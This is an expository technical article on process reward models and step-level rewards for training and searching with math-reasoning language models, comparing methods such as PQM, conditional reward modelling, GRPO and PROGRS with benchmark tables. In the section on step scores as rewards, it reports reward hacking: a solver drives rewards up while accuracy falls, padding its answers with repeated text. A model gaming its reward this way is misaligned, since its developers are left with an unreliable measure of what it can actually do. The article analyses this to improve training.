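Chen and colleagues also trained versions without one of the losses and used each in beam search, with five candidates per partial solution. If the search keeps one partial solution, all five candidates share a prefix. If it keeps three, the value model has to compare 15 candidates that follow three different prefixes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on Gaokao 2023, a harder set.

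| Value model | GSM8K, one kept | GSM8K, three kept | Gaokao, one kept | Gaokao, three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 85.9 | 86.5 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| No margin loss | 85.4 | 85.2 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| No value loss | 83.8 | 82.1 | 52.2 | 45.7 |

Without the value loss, accuracy on Gaokao fell by 6.5 points when the search kept three partial solutions instead of one, even though it explored more. Yet the value model trained without this loss was better than the full version at picking the preferred step in the training pairs. It had learned to rank steps that follow the same prefix but could not compare steps that follow different prefixes. Leaving out the value loss also removed a stage of the value model's training, which may explain why accuracy was lower when the search kept one partial solution, but probably not why it fell further when the search kept three.

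The margin loss helped too, especially on Gaokao. But Chen and colleagues found that a large γ pushed the predicted values towards −1 and 1, where the model could no longer tell good candidates apart.

In a later approach, conditional reward modelling, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to make scores comparable across solutions. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to make the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The score after step t is

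S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This product is meant to be the probability that a finished solution's answer is right. Training raises the final product for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones. From the solutions with wrong answers, the model also learns to place the first error at the labelled step.

When solutions to different problems were pooled and ranked by score, this model placed correct solutions nearer the top than the other models did. In the largest beam searches on MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter version reached 64.1 percent, against 61.1 for PQM and 60.1 for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data.

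Zhang and colleagues attribute the search results partly to better comparison across prefixes. But the model led PQM by 3.8 points in a small search that kept only one partial solution, where all candidates shared a prefix. The lead almost disappeared when the search kept four partial solutions and gave each a single continuation. Better judgement of individual steps may therefore explain much of the gain, although the model also led in larger searches that compared many prefixes.

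S(t) starts at 1 for every problem, however hard, and can only fall, so it also doesn't measure the solver's chance of success from a prefix. An engineer could not use it early in a solution to decide how many attempts to make.

### Step scores added up as rewards

If reinforcement learning adds up the step scores over a solution, the result depends on the zero point of the scores. Ten good steps scored 0.9 each total 9, while forty mediocre steps scored 0.5 each total 20. Subtracting 0.6 from every score keeps the steps in the same order but changes the totals to 3 and −4. Long, mediocre solutions can therefore be rewarded or penalised under the same ranking of steps, depending on the zero point.

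Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either an ordinary PRM or PQM as the only source of reward. The rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the trained model filled its responses with repeated text. In one example, it wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" again and again.

Accuracy kept improving when the reward for each step was log(1 − h(t)). The solver reached 77.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.6 for the ordinary PRM and 72.0 for PQM. The researchers attribute the improvement to the link between the step rewards and the final answer. A simpler explanation is that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so repeating a step can't raise the total. This reward could, however, favour stopping early, because a shorter solution has fewer chances to lose points.

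### Rewards relative to a group of samples

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, makes rewards relative by comparing several solutions to the same problem. Each solution's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong solution's is −0.38. If seven are right, each gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A right answer therefore counts for more on a problem that the solver usually fails. Adding the same amount to all eight rewards doesn't change their advantages, so an error that shifts every reward for a problem equally cancels out.

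Centring cannot remove errors that favour some solutions in the group over others. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) mix the PRM's score with a reward for the final answer before centring. They include the PRM because checking only the answer gives the same reward to sound solutions and to right answers reached through wrong steps. But suppose the two rewards have equal weight and a group contains one right solution with a PRM score of 0.9 and three wrong ones with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The mixed rewards are 0.95, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, with an average of 0.375. The wrong solution with the high PRM score is above that average, so training would make it more likely.

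*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, a method designed to prevent this. PROGRS adds a weighted process score for each solution to the usual GRPO advantage, which is based on final answers. The process score comes from a PRM fine-tuned by Park and colleagues, with a penalty when scores vary sharply within three neighbouring steps. For wrong solutions only, PROGRS subtracts the average process score of all the wrong solutions in the GRPO group before adding the score to the advantage.

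In one example, a solver has to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The reasoning looks orderly, and its process score is 0.736. PROGRS subtracts 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions in the group, which leaves 0.093.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver after training. The last two rows show results for other ways of making the process scores relative, used in place of the PROGRS rule.

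| Training method | Samples per problem | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 8.7 |
| Final answers only | 16 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 8.7 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9 | 59.0 | 12.0 |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 12.0 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1 | 50.3 | 10.7 |
| Centring on the whole group's average | 4 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Bradley-Terry ranking | 4 | 60.9 | 35.0 | 3.0 |

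On MATH500, uncentred process scores did slightly worse than final answers alone, and centring the wrong solutions added about seven points. The Bradley-Terry version did worst, so making scores relative was not enough by itself. Centring on the whole group's average did slightly better than PROGRS with four samples on AMC and AIME 2024, although the paper claims that PROGRS beat the alternatives on all six test sets.

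Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that their centring reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same fixed amount from every solution, but they subtract only from wrong solutions, which also increases the reward for being right. Wrong solutions had an average process score of about 0.56. If right ones averaged 0.80, centring would widen the gap from 0.24 to 0.80. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger reward for right answers. Researchers could test this by centring on the whole group's average and adding a fixed bonus for right answers.

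The results were also less consistent when the solver had 7 billion parameters. PROGRS did best on three of the six sets, including MATH500, where it scored 81.5 percent. Training on final answers alone did best on the other three and scored 66.0 percent on AMC, compared with 57.0 percent for PROGRS.

If every solution in a group is wrong, the final answers don't distinguish between them, so PROGRS relies on the process scores. The solver may then learn from an attempt that was nearly correct, but it may also learn to write wrong solutions that are more convincing.

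### Training without step scores

Some developers avoid these problems by not using learned step rewards. In 2025, the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with rewards from automatic checks of final answers. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking and cost. In reward hacking, a solver earns more reward without solving more problems, as with the repeated text described above. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that running a PRM on every solution can make training substantially more expensive. Their comparison of sample numbers leaves out this expense.

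Jia and colleagues' result that outcome data can in theory replace step labels with limited drawbacks also supports this choice, as does the fact that GRPO already rewards steps implicitly. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that, under two assumptions about the training set-up, training on final answers is equivalent to training with a particular kind of step reward. When several solutions in a group begin with the same text, the reward for that text is their average final reward, which is a rollout estimate of how likely the solver is to succeed after that text.

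The proof relies on the fact that replacing numbers with their average doesn't change their sum. If three solutions share an opening, the update for that opening adds up their three advantages, so replacing each advantage with the average of the three gives the same update. The step rewards are therefore another way to describe the ordinary update and add no information.

However, they reveal a weakness in GRPO. Suppose three of six solutions share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The solutions with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes that opening less likely even though the best solution starts with it. The effect is also three times as strong because three solutions contain the opening.

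The paper's remedy is to divide the update for each piece of text by the number of solutions that share it. In two tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics sets from 48.4 to 55.8 percent in one and from 53.9 to 57.4 percent in the other. With a small Llama model, accuracy rose by 1.6 points in one test and fell by 0.2 in the other.

Implicit step rewards are common but may cover only a small part of a solution. Of 6,700 groups of six solutions, all but 12 had a shared opening, but a group counts as having one even if only two of its solutions start with the same word. After the solutions diverge, each later step gets only its own solution's final reward. The shared portion grew during training.

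Training without step scores works only if something else can judge the result. Proofs and open-ended answers often have no simple answer check. Even where one exists, it provides no guidance when every solution in a group fails. To address this, Agnihotri and Kapoor took problems that a small solver mostly failed and gave wrong solutions partial credit for the expected share of steps before the first error. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7 percent, compared with 75.3 for answer checks alone, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

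Rewards based on final answers also don't check the reasoning independently. A step such as "there are 2 days in a day", from the face-mask problem, gets a high implicit reward if the solutions that contain it reach the right answer. Because these rewards exist only for groups of training samples, they can't help someone inspect a single new solution.

### Decisions that need a threshold

A ranking of candidate steps isn't enough to decide whether to stop a solution attempt, withhold its answer or send a step to a person for review. If a solver's chances of success after three possible steps are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the first step is the best, but the solver will still fail 94 percent of the time after taking it.

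Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and no answer is worth 0. If Q is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when

Q − 4(1 − Q) > 0, or Q > 0.8.

In the coin problem, S has a chance of 0.90 after sub-question A and should answer, while W has a chance of 0.55 and should abstain. Comparing A with B gives the same result for both solvers, so we can't tell from comparisons that the two should make different decisions.

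Progress scores have a meaningful zero, which can help a solver decide whether to undo a step that lowered its chances of success. But a step that raises the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05 gets a positive score even though the solver will still fail 19 times out of 20.

To decide whether to flag a step for human review, an engineer needs the probability that the step is wrong. The probability of reaching a correct final answer isn't suitable, because a strong solver may recover from the mistake. If a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $40, flagging a step is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is above 5 percent, assuming the reviewer would catch the error.

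If a reviewer has time for exactly 50 steps a day, a ranking is enough to choose them, but it must cover steps from different problems and prefixes. The reviewer would also get 50 steps on a day when the solver made no mistakes.

Park and colleagues found that the same PRM can overestimate different solvers' chances of success by different amounts, so a threshold chosen for one solver may not suit another.

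### Adding a scale to comparisons

An engineer can combine comparisons with a few measured success probabilities. Chen and colleagues did something similar by training on both pairs and search values, but their method needs a value for every step. A cheaper approach would be to learn the gaps between steps from comparisons and then use rollouts to measure one step after each prefix that matters. If L is the log-odds of success and r is the score learned from comparisons, then

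L(b) = L(a) − [r(a) − r(b)].

In the coin problem, comparisons made for S give a gap of 1.79 between A and B. If rollouts show that W succeeds 55 percent of the time after A, its log-odds there are 0.20. Its log-odds after B should be 0.20 − 1.79 = −1.59, a success probability of 0.17, which is correct. If the learned gap is exact, 64 rollouts after A would give the estimated success probabilities standard errors of about 0.06 after A and 0.04 after B.

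If the scores already have the same zero point after every prefix, one correction may be enough for all of them. Agnihotri and Kapoor use such a correction for whole answers, in a test of their own company's model. The model estimates the probability p that an answer is right, and a formula adjusts it:

adjusted probability = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The researchers fit a and b to labelled examples. They report that about 100 labels are enough, though they used 1,024 in their training experiments. With the adjusted probability as the only reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter solver improved from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on MATH500. Training on answer checks gave 76.9 percent, while random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

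But on training problems that the solver usually failed, the adjusted probabilities averaged 0.28, although only 17 percent of the answers were right. A system with a threshold of 0.25 would have accepted a typical answer that it should have rejected. The labelled examples should therefore include problems as hard as those on which the system will make decisions.

If two solvers disagree about which step is better, measuring only one step on the new solver cannot correct the predicted order. Solver C succeeds 30 percent of the time after A, which is a log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting the gap learned from S predicts 7 percent success after B, but the true rate is 50 percent. Engineers can look for such errors by measuring both steps on the new solver after a sample of prefixes and comparing the gap with the one learned from S.
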